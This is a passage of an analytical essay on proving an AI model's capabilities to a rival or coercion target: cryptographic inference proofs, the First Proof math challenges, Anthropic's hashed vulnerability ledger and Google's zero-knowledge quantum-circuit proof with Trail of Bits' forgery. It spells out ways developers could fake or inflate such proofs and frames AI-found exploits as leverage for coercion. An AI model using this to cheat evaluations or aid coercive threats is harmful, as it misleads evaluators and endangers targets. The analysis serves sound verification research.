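A proof that committed weights produced the answers mostly removes the suspicion that human experts solved the problems in secret. But the proof must cover everything the model read, because developers often give a model private instructions before the question, and these could contain the solution. The target should see the whole input, or get a proof that the hidden part is the same for every question and was fixed before the test.

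Experts could also have put the answers into the weights. A model trained on the test questions may repeat the answers, and the proof of its score would still be valid. Writing new questions after the developer has committed to the weights prevents this. South and colleagues allow for tests that people choose as they go, for example to look for weaknesses. But the target then has to write questions that are hard enough to be impressive but have answers it can check, as mathematicians did with research problems for First Proof.

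A developer can also run the model many times and show only the best result. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model can fail a question on one run and answer it correctly on the next. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, fifty private attempts give the developer a 99.5 percent chance of at least one success. As with unreliable exploits, the target can prevent this by supplying the random numbers after the developer has committed to the weights. The proof then shows that the model used those numbers, so each question gets only one attempt.

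The score is still only an estimate of the model's true success rate. If a model solves 60 of 100 new problems, its true success rate on problems of that kind is between about 50 and 70 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A proof establishes that the model solved 60, but only testing it on more problems can narrow that range.

The score also does not reveal how large the model is. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps a large model's design and parameter count but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model, and the proof still passes. This would cheat a customer who had paid for the large model, but it would do little to reassure a target of coercion, since a small model with the same score would be cheaper to run in many copies.

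Agents raise a further problem because the results of their web searches, programs, and any laboratory tests they order become part of the model's next input. A dishonest developer could put an expert's solution in a false search result, and the proof would show only that the model responded to it. If a program always gives the same output from the same input, a zkVM can prove its result, though this takes extra computation. For a web page or an experiment, someone must vouch for the result with a signature. Chiesa and colleagues' impossibility result shows that cryptography has no general way to remove the need for this signer while keeping the secret.

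For a coercer, the most useful test would probably combine a proof about the model with a proof about exploits. The target would choose twenty programs, and for each one the developer would prove that its committed model, given only the program's code, produced an input that takes control of the program. The input would stay secret. This would show how often the model succeeds and that it found the flaws without human help. At a million tokens per program, the proofs about the model would take about 50 GPU-hours at FlashProve's rate, although the proofs about the tools it used might take much longer.

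It would also make the statement less useful to the target's engineers. The prover would no longer have to name a program the target depends on, because the target could choose programs it doesn't use. If the model took control of 12 of the 20, the target would have good reason to expect that the model could take control of many others, but wouldn't know which ones.

The target must judge how far that expectation should reach. Its own systems may be better built than the twenty programs, and if it picks programs that closely resemble its own, the results will show its engineers where to look for weaknesses. The test also has no defenders. The programs don't change while the model works on them, but the operators of a power grid can notice an intruder, cut off its access and restore the power by hand. They can also run their own AI models. A test could include a simulated network with people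 defending it, but the target would then have to show a hostile state how it defends itself.

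## Public use: committed answers and hashed findings

A target of coercion could write new problems to test a secret AI model. In 2026 a group of mathematicians publicly tested AI companies' models this way. Anthropic has published hashes of thousands of software flaws that its models found. Neither case involved a threat, so both show how these methods work when the parties have little reason to sabotage them.

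### The challenge protocol

A prover can demonstrate an ability without a cryptographic proof by solving problems that someone else has chosen. Call the two parties the solver and the setter. In a careful version, the challenge runs as follows:

1. The setter collects problems that it has solved but never published, so the solver can't look up the answers or have met them in training.
2. The setter publishes a commitment to its answers. When it opens the commitment later, everyone can see that the problems had solutions and that it didn't change them to suit the result.
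3. The setter publishes the problems and a deadline. A short deadline leaves the solver less time to recruit human experts.
4. The solver publishes a hash of its answers before the deadline, and the answers themselves afterwards. Nobody can copy them in the meantime, and the solver can't revise them once it has seen the setter's.
5. The setter opens its commitment, and experts grade the solver's answers without knowing whose they are, so they can't favour or punish anyone.

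If the answer is a number, opening the commitment is enough to grade a submission. A theorem can have many correct proofs, so the setter's proof shows only that the problem was solvable, and experts have to judge whether a submitted proof is correct. A target that doesn't want to look convinced could find fault with a good proof. Publishing the proofs and the referees' reports makes this harder to get away with.

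The solver discloses its answers, which does little harm in mathematics because a rival can rarely use a theorem against its author. The answers also reveal almost nothing about how the solver built the model. But they are evidence only about problems like those in the test, a limit that Bellare and Goldreich included in their definition of ability.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a target thinks a claimed capability has a 20 percent chance of being real. A capable system would solve each problem with probability 0.9, and an incapable one with probability 0.3. Each solved problem is three times as likely if the claim is true, so solving all five of five problems multiplies the odds by 3<sup>5</sup> = 243. The odds that the claim is true rise from 1 to 4 to about 61 to 1, which is a probability of about 98 percent.

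One failure would weaken the evidence considerably. An incapable system fails seven times as often as a capable one (0.7 against 0.1), so four passes out of five would multiply the odds that the system is capable by only 81/7, or about 12. The target would then put the probability at 74 percent.

Hidden help from human experts is harder to rule out. If a capable system would solve each problem with probability 0.9 and the experts with probability 0.8, five correct answers out of five multiply the odds of a capable system over a helped one by (0.9/0.8)<sup>5</sup>, or about 1.8. Suppose the target starts with a 20 percent chance that the system is capable, 20 percent that experts are helping, and 60 percent that neither is true. After five correct answers, these become 64 percent, 35 percent and less than 1 percent. The target is now almost certain that either a capable system or human experts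 solved the problems, but it still can't tell which.

Setting more problems would be a slow way to find out, because a capable system also fails occasionally and would need about 150 problems on average to build up a factor of 243 over the experts. Running the test in a way that keeps the experts out takes much less effort.

The calculation treats the problems as independent. Five versions of one problem would provide little more evidence than one, because a system that can solve one version can probably solve them all. The target also has to guess the probabilities, and the probability for an incapable system rises whenever public models improve.

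### February 2026: ten questions with encrypted answers

In *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and nine other mathematicians set ten questions from their own unpublished research, in fields from stochastic analysis to numerical linear algebra. They had already solved each one with a proof of about five pages or less. They put encrypted answers on a website, promised to release them on 13 February, and invited anyone to try the questions with AI before then.

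Encryption hides an answer as well as a commitment does, but some encryption schemes don't bind the owner to one answer. The owner can prepare one file that decrypts to different texts under two different keys. Nobody has accused the mathematicians of this, but someone might accuse a hostile target of it, and a published hash of the answers would rule out such a switch.

The setters also had trouble keeping the questions fresh. They had tried about 20 candidate questions on models from Google and OpenAI to see roughly where the models began to fail. They switched off the option to share data for training, but Google still kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. Both companies, which were likely contestants, therefore had some of the questions on their servers, though not the answers. Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that a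 nearly identical proof for question 9 already existed, and that an archived copy of one setter's website contained a sketch of the proof for question 1, which the models still couldn't complete.

In the question setters' own tests, with one attempt per question, the models produced a confident proof for every question, but only the proofs for questions 9 and 10 were correct.

OpenAI posted ten proof attempts by an unreleased model at about the time the answers came out. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) put the number at five or more, with several attempts still under review. The company had changed its mind about question 2 after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

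OpenAI also disclosed that its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and had asked it to expand parts of proofs after hearing from experts. For some questions they picked the best of several attempts. The model was still in training that week, and it solved question 6 two days before question 4, so the test didn't measure a single fixed system. OpenAI remarked that a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the problems in a week. In the example's terms, that puts the hidden experts' chance of success uncomfortably close to the model's.

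A month later, Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reported that five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia appeared to have six correct proofs, though experts disagreed about one of them. Together the companies had solved up to eight of the ten problems, at least partially, while people using public models had solved three in total. Howlett suggests that the gap could come from better unreleased models, better software around the models, or undisclosed human input. Google said that no human had intervened, but nobody outside the company could check this.

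A target of coercion would similarly have good evidence that its rival could produce the proofs, but weak evidence about how the rival did so.

### Later batches: the setters run the test

For the second batch, the setters ran the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four systems on ten new problems, with human proofs of up to eight pages. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, programs that call a public model many times and have it check its own work. University teams built these at UCLA, at Princeton, and jointly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus.

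The mathematicians who contributed problems wrote down beforehand what was new in their solution and how hard they thought it was. They tried the problems on AI models only under an arrangement that stopped the providers from keeping the data, and those models solved none of the ten. The organisers then loaded each system onto a rented computer that they controlled and gave it 24 hours to work on the problems without further human input.

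Thirty specialists served as referees. The organisers gave the solutions animal names to hide their origin and sent each one to two or three referees. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or if its errors were so easy to fix that the correction would need no review. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. On one problem, about random changes in a heated rod, a system found a correct proof using an approach that the human authors had not used. On another, in geometry, no system made substantial progress.

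Some correct proofs showed little originality. Three systems solved a problem about folded strips by adapting a published paper on a closely related question, and two of them never cited it. Referees also found that the systems often explained the routine parts of an argument in great detail but covered the difficult step only briefly. Borrowing hardly matters to a coercer, since an adapted exploit still works, but it affects how far a target should expect the ability to extend to problems with no published precedent.

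The models still ran on the companies' computers, and the test software sent them the questions over the internet. A dishonest company could in principle have had people answer the questions, which may be why Abouzaid and colleagues call the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed". An inference proof like FlashProve's could rule this out. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's input and output totalled about 1.5 million tokens over the ten problems, so at FlashProve's published rate the proof would take about four hours on one GPU. Longer sequences and a larger model would increase that time.

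The organisers admitted only models that the public could use, which excluded Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). The rule suits a service to mathematicians, but it leaves out the models that a coercer would want to demonstrate.

By October the public models had improved considerably. The third batch allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and deducted marks for wrong answers, so a system scored better by leaving a problem unanswered than by answering it wrongly. First Proof (2026), now the name of the organisers' foundation, reported that the ETH-led harness solved nine problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven without a harness. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

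| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | The contestants | The organisers | The organisers |
| Who graded | Informal discussion | 30 referees | 30 referees |
| Public model without a harness | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Best result by any system | 6, one of them disputed | 6 or 7 | 9 |
| What OpenAI's public model cost to run | not listed | $117 | $36 |

Sources disagree on how many problems the ETH-led harness solved in June. Castelvecchi credits it with six, but First Proof says it solved two more in October than in June, which implies a June total of seven. The June figure of five for OpenAI's model comes from the same comparison. Each batch had different problems, and nobody has measured whether the batches were equally hard.

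Even so, the trend shows how quickly a challenge result goes out of date. If a rival with only public models can solve each problem with probability 0.3, solving five out of five multiplies the odds that a system is truly capable by 243. If that probability rises to 0.7, the same result multiplies the odds by only about 3.5. A coercer that passed February's test with a secret model would have needed a harder test by October.

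The October test also included a harness built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. All its submissions contained major errors, and it cost about $2,000 to run. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists it as the only one of the five systems with an open-weight base, so the result may partly reflect that particular harness. Still, the referees thought the Kimi system generally less capable than the best closed model of December 2025, which suggests that a challenge can reveal a lead when one exists.

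### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results and include claims about famous open problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company did not name the model or publish its prompts. The company did release shortened accounts of the model's reasoning for ten of the groups, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

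This is the challenge protocol without an independent setter, since OpenAI decided which problems to pose, about 4,000 of them, and which results were significant enough to publish. If each group answered one problem, the model succeeded about 9 percent of the time, but the true rate is unknown because OpenAI hasn't published the problems that the model failed to solve. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland has asked it to do so. Some mathematicians also suspect that the model chose some of the problems itself, because the questions are so specific. If so, it might have found many that nobody had tried very hard to solve.

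Hidden experts are much less likely to explain the results on open problems than those on February's questions. If a secret team could solve one open problem in a thousand, it would have produced about four results from 4,000 problems, not 372. People could still have supplied ideas rather than whole proofs. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas for its September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI denied it.

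The results also have to be correct. OpenAI supplied many of them with machine-checkable proofs in Lean, the language that FlashProve's developers used for one of their verifiers. Infobae reported that about 42 percent of the main results had such a proof by late November. Sutherland expects most of the others to be right or repairable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

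OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error in one that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* says OpenAI also revised 14 others. Infobae credits outside experts with catching the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it. OpenAI keeps earlier versions public when it makes corrections, so readers can count the errors.

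Publishing proofs works fairly well for a company that wants to be believed without explaining its methods. A rival can read every proof and still not know how to build the model, though it does learn that such a model is possible, which may be very valuable. The rival also can't tell whether one model produced all 722 manuscripts under the same conditions. OpenAI says that most results followed one fixed procedure, with exceptions including a result on the Riemann zeta function. It could have tied the results to a single model by publishing a hash of the weights before the test and providing proofs of inference.

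### Hiding a formal proof

A month before the release, OpenAI announced that its model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, without saying which ones. Mathematicians complained that they could not check such a claim. If the company had Lean proofs at that point, it could have named the theorems and kept the proofs secret, using a method that Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh described in *zkPi* (2024).

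Lean treats a theorem as a type, much as other programming languages have types for numbers and text, and a proof as an expression of that type. A small program called the kernel checks the proof by applying a fixed list of rules, each of which gives the type of a larger expression from the types of its parts. The claim "I hold an expression of this type" can therefore be checked mechanically. In a zero-knowledge proof of that claim, the theorem is the statement and the expression is the witness. zkPi converts each use of a rule into equations, and the prover shows in zero knowledge that she can satisfy them all.

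The amount of computation depends on the length of the proof when every step is written out. With a limit of about four and a half minutes per theorem, zkPi could handle 57.9 percent of the theorems in Lean's standard library, but only 14.1 percent of those in mathlib, a much larger mathematics library for Lean. A new research result usually builds on many library theorems and adds a long argument of its own. The prover could save work by treating published library theorems as already proved, because their proofs are public and anyone can check them. Newer proof systems have probably also reduced the computation needed for the rest, as they have for AI models.

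Somebody has to write the Lean proof first, and OpenAI had not done this for more than half of its main results, even with help from its own model. Readers also need to confirm that the Lean statement matches the prover's English claim, since a wrong definition can turn a famous conjecture into a trivial statement. They can do this without seeing the proof.

Hiding the proof would be most useful to a coercer when the proof itself contains the secret. For example, a proof that codebreaking is easier than people think might give a fast method that any reader could use. If the proof were hidden, the target would learn that its codes were weak but not how to break them. It would also know to stop using those codes.

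### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic (2026) publishes a ledger of flaws that its models, including Claude Mythos Preview, have found in open-source software. Most outsiders could not test the most capable version of Mythos when the findings began to accumulate, so the ledger gives them something to check the company's claims against. Each entry is a SHA-3-512 hash of one finding's details. The public sees more of an entry as the finding moves through disclosure.

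| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before the software's maintainers know | The hash and a commitment date |
| After Anthropic has reported the flaw | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure period ends | Also an identifier, the name of the project and the type of flaw |
| If Anthropic withdraws the entry | The hash and date remain, with a mark that the entry is withdrawn |

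On 2 November 2026 the ledger had 7,349 entries. The models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 (94.2 percent) to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of 629 that they had fixed.

The 94.2 percent applies only to the findings the firms reviewed. Anthropic prioritizes flaws that look serious, so the rate could be different among the other 31,590 candidates. It also sent 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without an outside review, and warns that these may include false alarms. The firms agreed with Claude's severity rating for 88 percent of 1,868 findings, but they rated only 170 of the 302 findings that Claude called critical as critical.

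A hash in the ledger stops the company from rewriting the finding later, for example by replacing a vague suspicion with a precise description once somebody else has published the flaw. Like any unopened commitment, it is not evidence that the finding is true.

For the same reason, withdrawn entries have to stay visible. Suppose a company commits to 1,000 guesses about flaws, 50 turn out to be right, and it deletes the rest. The ledger would then show 50 correct predictions and no mistakes. If the 950 withdrawn entries stayed visible, readers could see that the company was right 5 percent of the time. A company could get a similar effect by never opening its bad entries, so readers should also check how many old entries remain unopened. Opening entries at random, as in the example of the 20 committed exploits, would be a stronger safeguard, although entries about unfixed flaws would have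 to stay closed until the flaws were fixed.

Anthropic says that the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed it, so an entry dated 1 March doesn't prove that the hash existed on that day. If an independent archive saved the page with that hash on 5 March, that would show the hash existed by then. Anthropic also publishes a hash of the data behind each version of the page. This lets readers detect later changes to the figures, but only if someone outside the company kept a copy of the earlier hash.

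### What the opened entries answer

A sceptic can object that a company announcing thousands of secret flaws is asking people to take its word for them. Nobody can tell from the hashes what the flaws are, and the firms that vouch for the findings work for Anthropic. There was no good reply to this objection when the ledger contained only hashes.

The opened entries partly address this objection. By November the page listed about 95 public records in CVE, the standard catalogue of software flaws. They include flaws in the Linux kernel, OpenSSL and the database PostgreSQL, and one in FreeBSD that let an attacker run code remotely without logging in. Anyone can look up the software, read the fix and check whether the flaw was real. The maintainers who wrote the fixes had no stake in Anthropic's claims, and Anthropic calls the number of fixes a more reliable measure than its firms' verdicts.

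Those records cover little more than 1 percent of the ledger, and they aren't a random sample, because a flaw is more likely to get a public record if its maintainers responded and thought it worth one. So they are strong evidence that the models can find serious flaws in important software, but weaker evidence that the thousands of closed entries are equally good. They also don't show how much the company's staff helped the models, though it is hard to believe that people found most of the nearly 38,000 candidates.

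Anthropic wants flaws fixed, so it tells the maintainers about each one before it opens the entry. A coercer would want to keep its exploits, and it would give one up each time it opened an entry. It could therefore open entries only for software that its target doesn't use. The target would see a growing record of real flaws and would have reason to fear that some of the closed entries concerned its own systems.

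The ledger also gives some idea of how much a coercer would lose by disclosing a flaw. Maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported. Many reports were probably recent, and a threatened government would patch faster. But even a published fix protects only those who install it, so a flaw can stay useful to an attacker for some time after it is disclosed.

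## Public use: Google's proof of a secret quantum circuit

OpenAI's manuscripts and Anthropic's ledger came without zero-knowledge proofs, but Google published two at the end of March 2026 about a discovery it considered dangerous. Its quantum computing laboratory, Google Quantum AI, and researchers from Stanford, Berkeley and the Ethereum Foundation claimed to have found a way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography behind Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the internet with far fewer computing resources than earlier methods. The team kept the method secret and published the proofs to show that it had one.

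### What the team found and why it kept it secret

Elliptic-curve cryptography uses much the same kind of secret as Schnorr's protocol, but with points on a curve and a rule for adding two points to get a third. An owner picks a secret number, adds up that many copies of a fixed starting point, and publishes the result. With 256-bit numbers, no ordinary computer can feasibly work back from the result to the secret. A large enough quantum computer could, using an algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994. Anyone who recovered the secret number behind a Bitcoin address could spend its coins.

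The size of the computer needed depends on the circuit, which is the list of operations it carries out. Logical qubits are the circuit's working memory, and each consists of hundreds of physical qubits that correct errors. The running time depends largely on the number of Toffoli gates, which flip one bit if two others are both 1. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) claimed to have designed two circuits for the whole attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. The previous design with the fewest Toffoli gates needed about 200 million of them and roughly twice as many logical qubits. They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run either new circuit in minutes.

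The team had published similar results in full before. Craig Gidney, who found the new method, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that this time he met objections to doing so. He thought it unlikely that a code-breaking quantum computer would exist within years, but gave it more than a 10 percent chance. If one did, some companies would not have replaced their cryptography in time, and a published circuit might help attackers more than defenders. The proofs were a compromise that would give defenders the resource estimates they needed for planning and keep the circuits from attackers.

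Babbush and colleagues also worried that if they published nothing, people who overestimated the resources needed for an attack would put off replacing their cryptography. Publishing an unsupported estimate worried them too, because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, which an unfounded alarm can damage. Google's announcement, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026), mentions that the company "engaged with the U.S. government" before publishing. It doesn't describe what officials wanted, so their influence on the decision is unclear.

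### What the proofs established

An ordinary computer can't simulate the whole attack. But most of the cost lies in one step that the attack repeats, which is adding two points, and this step is ordinary arithmetic. The secret circuits use only operations that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently when it tests one input at a time. The team could therefore write a program that checks a circuit, and run it in a zkVM. The program works as follows:

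1. It reads the secret circuit and publishes its hash, which commits the team to that circuit.
2. It uses the circuit's own bytes to generate 9,024 test inputs.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input and stops if any answer is wrong.
4. It counts the qubits, the operations and the average number of Toffoli gates, and accepts the circuit only if all three are within stated limits.

The limits were 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates for one circuit, and 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates for the other. Both had to use at most 17 million operations in total. The full attack needs 28 additions, and each also needs 196,608 gates to look up precomputed points. For the first circuit this makes

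28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million gates,

which is within the 90 million that the team claimed.

The statement reveals some of the design, including the use of lookups. Babbush and colleagues argue that this would not surprise an expert, because all recent designs have these features. Competitors also learn from the statement how small a circuit can be.

The 9,024 inputs are only a sample of the possible ones. A circuit that gives the wrong answer on 1 percent of inputs would pass the test with probability

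0.99<sup>9,024</sup> ≈ 4 × 10<sup>−40</sup>,

or about 4 in 10<sup>40</sup>. The test is much weaker against rarer errors. A circuit that is wrong on 0.1 percent of inputs passes with probability 0.999<sup>9,024</sup>, or about once in 8,000 tries.

As with any Fiat–Shamir proof, a prover can make those tries in private. She can get a new set of inputs by changing the circuit in a way that doesn't affect what it computes, such as adding two operations that cancel out. She can stop each try at the first wrong answer, which comes after about 1,000 inputs on average, and publish a proof only for the version that passes. The proofs therefore support the claim that the circuits are right at least 99 percent of the time, but not the claim that they are always right.

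That is probably enough for an attacker. Designers deliberately accept rare errors because a circuit can be smaller if it doesn't have to handle every unusual input. According to Babbush and colleagues, wrong answers on 1 percent of inputs would make the algorithm fail at most 1 percent of the time. The security firm Symbolic Software objects in *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* that the attack chains 28 additions together, and that Babbush and colleagues do not analyse how the errors combine. This objection matters less if the true error rate is well below 1 percent.

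A more important limit is that nobody has a machine that could run the attack. The best devices have hundreds of qubits, as Scott Aaronson wrote in the comments on *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*. The estimate of 500,000 qubits assumes that engineers can keep error rates low at a scale they have never reached. The proofs show that Google has an important part of the attack, but they don't cover any part of this estimate.

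The curve is a public standard, so there is no doubt that the tested curve is the one Bitcoin uses. Someone threatening a power grid would have the added difficulty of showing that the tested system matches the real one.

These proofs would, however, be poor evidence from someone who claimed to have a large quantum computer. The software used elliptic curves in the final step to make the proofs short and zero-knowledge. As Babbush and colleagues point out, a large quantum computer could break those curves too, and its owner could then forge the proof. A state claiming to have such a computer would need a proof system that does not depend on elliptic curves.

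### The forged proof

On 17 April 2026, less than three weeks after Google's publication, the security company Trail of Bits announced a proof with better figures. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* reports that Google's original software accepted the proof as valid.

| Stated limit | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Trail of Bits' forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
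| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |

Trail of Bits had found flaws in the program that checks the circuits, and had not made an advance in quantum computing. To save computation, the program left parts of its input unchecked, so a malformed circuit could perform gates that the program didn't count. The program also accepted some operations that a quantum computer can't perform. The forged circuit actually used about 6 million Toffoli gates.

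A count of zero would have made any expert suspicious, but the forger could have chosen a believable number instead. So until Google patched the flaws in the program, a reader of the original proofs couldn't rule out that Google had used the same trick. Trail of Bits says the flaws don't affect Google's scientific claims.

The zkVM had correctly proved that the program accepted a secret input. That showed the input was a small quantum circuit only if the program checked everything it was supposed to check. Dan Boneh, one of the cryptographers behind zkPi, was among the program's authors, so a target can't assume that expertise will prevent such mistakes.

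If a target thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the checking program has an exploitable flaw, that risk is far larger than the risk of a bad circuit passing the sampled tests by luck. It then hardly matters whether a bad circuit would pass 4 times in 10<sup>40</sup> or 4 times in 10<sup>10</sup>.

Public review reduces the risk. Trail of Bits credits its discovery to Google's decision to publish the simulator with good documentation, and the patched program is more trustworthy than the original. But a government that receives a threat with a deadline may have to decide before anyone has finished checking the code.

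### How long the secret lasted

On 1 June 2026 André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published the full designs of two circuits that need similar resources to Google's. In *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, Schrottenloher (2026) reports that they use slightly more qubits than Google's and fewer gates. Ivezic (2026), in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, counts 63 days from Google's proofs to the reconstruction.

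| Circuit for one addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Google's figures are the upper limits it proved, so its actual circuits may be smaller. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026) gives the same caution when it compares a later design with Google's.

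The main idea came from a paper about a different quantum algorithm that members of the Google team had written a few months earlier. The part of adding two points that takes the most resources is a multiplication, which designers carry out with a version of Euclid's algorithm, a long series of simple steps such as halving and subtracting. A quantum circuit can't throw away its intermediate results, so they fill up its memory. The paper's technique is to keep a compact record of which steps the algorithm took and replay them later to get the result. Gidney writes that anyone could have worked out the secret by reading the team's papers, and that the team did not expect the secret to last the year.

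A public proof has to come with the program that checks the claim, so Google had also given its competitors a tool for grading their own attempts. According to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026), the company Eigen Labs used Google's program to launch a public contest on 30 May, two days before Schrottenloher's paper appeared. More than 100 people took part, with help from AI agents.

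The contest scored each circuit by multiplying its qubits by its Toffoli gates. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 July the best circuit used 1,151 qubits and about 1.3 million gates. Its score was about 1.5 billion, half the 3.0 billion that Google's limits imply. This comparison overstates the improvement, because one of the two points the contest circuit adds is an ordinary number known in advance. A version suited to the full attack used 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million gates, which is still below both of Google's circuits.

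AI systems can use automatic grading to search for better designs. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed circuits and a separate program checked and scored them. On seven of eight tasks, the resulting circuits used fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best known ones. On the eighth, the search found a new design for modular inversion, the step that had used most of the resources in older attacks on elliptic curves. A coercer whose claim is precise enough for a program to check may therefore be giving its rival's AI systems an exact description of what to look for and a way to recognise it.

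Two months is a poor estimate of how long other secrets would last. This one was unusually exposed because the key idea was already in print and anyone in the field was free to work on it. Reading papers would not be enough to reproduce a trained model's weights, or an exploit that depends on how one country has configured its grid. But only one researcher solved this problem, and a rival government could assign far more people to one. The case also can't show how soon someone would have found the circuits if Google had said nothing.

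### The argument over the method

After the reconstruction, Gidney gave three reasons to expect such proofs to fail at keeping research secret.

The first is that announcing a solution and refusing to share it attracts attention by making people curious. Quantum computing is such a small field that wide publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. He says the public contest was a direct result of the paper.

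Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find, as Stephenson and colleagues argued about inventions. Gidney recalls George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Attention and this knowledge both increase the damage from disclosure in the bargaining model, and could push it past the threshold.

His last reason is that the proof identifies who has the secret, so anyone who wants it knows whom to threaten. He writes that if code-breaking quantum computers already existed, it would be foolish to announce that you alone knew how to run their attacks with far fewer resources. A state can protect its staff better than a researcher can protect himself, but it would still be telling rival spies which laboratory to target. Any believable claim to have such a secret creates the same risk, whether or not it uses cryptography.

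Gidney concluded: "We should just publish openly." He had enjoyed the experiment, but thought the benefits negligible and the costs many.

His colleagues Babbush and Neven had argued the opposite in March, when they urged other research teams to use the same method and hoped it would become a model for the field. Succinct's *Google Uses SP1 to Prove Quantum Security Threat* describes the case as the first use of zero-knowledge proofs to disclose a new vulnerability responsibly, and predicts that more research will become too sensitive to publish in full. Succinct makes the zkVM that Google used, so it has a commercial interest in this prediction.

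Many security specialists were sceptical from the start. The secrecy reminded Aaronson of the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need and did not publish the answer. The cryptographers and security experts he most respects rejected the comparison and told him that decades of experience favour publishing. He also doubted that the secrecy would help much, because other groups might soon find the circuit once they knew it existed.

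Trail of Bits adds that defenders eventually need the technical details, which are usually withheld until people have had time to install a fix. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the fix is important, but it can't replace the later disclosure. Google is a credible prover, but Symbolic Software worries that if this method became normal, less credible provers could also ask the public to act on evidence that nobody can fully examine.

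The Scientific American summary of Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* says that the secrecy "backfired". That seems too harsh if Google mainly wanted to warn people, since the warning reached them and no attacker had a machine that could run the circuits. But the secrecy failed quickly, and probably contributed to its own failure. This would matter much more to a coercer than it did to Google.

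### Whether the proofs changed anyone's behaviour

Cloudflare, which protects and delivers many of the world's websites, responded within about a week. On 7 April, Cloudflare (2026) announced that it now aimed to make all its products resistant to quantum computers by 2029. Most of them already used encryption that a quantum computer should not be able to break, so the remaining work was mainly on authentication, which stops an attacker from impersonating a website or sending out a false software update.

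The post names Google's result as one of the reasons and mentions that Google gave a zero-knowledge proof instead of the algorithm. But it calls another result published the same day a bigger breakthrough. The company Oratomic had estimated that a different type of quantum computer could break a similar curve with only 10,000 physical qubits. Oratomic explained its basic approach but deliberately left out important details. Cloudflare took the estimate seriously without mentioning any proof of it.

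Cloudflare also noted that Google had set its own target of 2029 and was prioritizing authentication, and took this as a sign that Google feared a code-breaking machine as soon as 2030. The published proofs can't have prompted the 2029 target, because Babbush and Neven say Google had already introduced it, but the unpublished result may have influenced it.

The proofs were therefore one of several things that prompted Cloudflare to act, and probably not the most important. Google's reputation might have been enough without them. The post also appeared ten days before Trail of Bits announced its forgery. If Cloudflare relied on the proofs at all, it relied on a checking program that still had the flaws and would have accepted a false claim.

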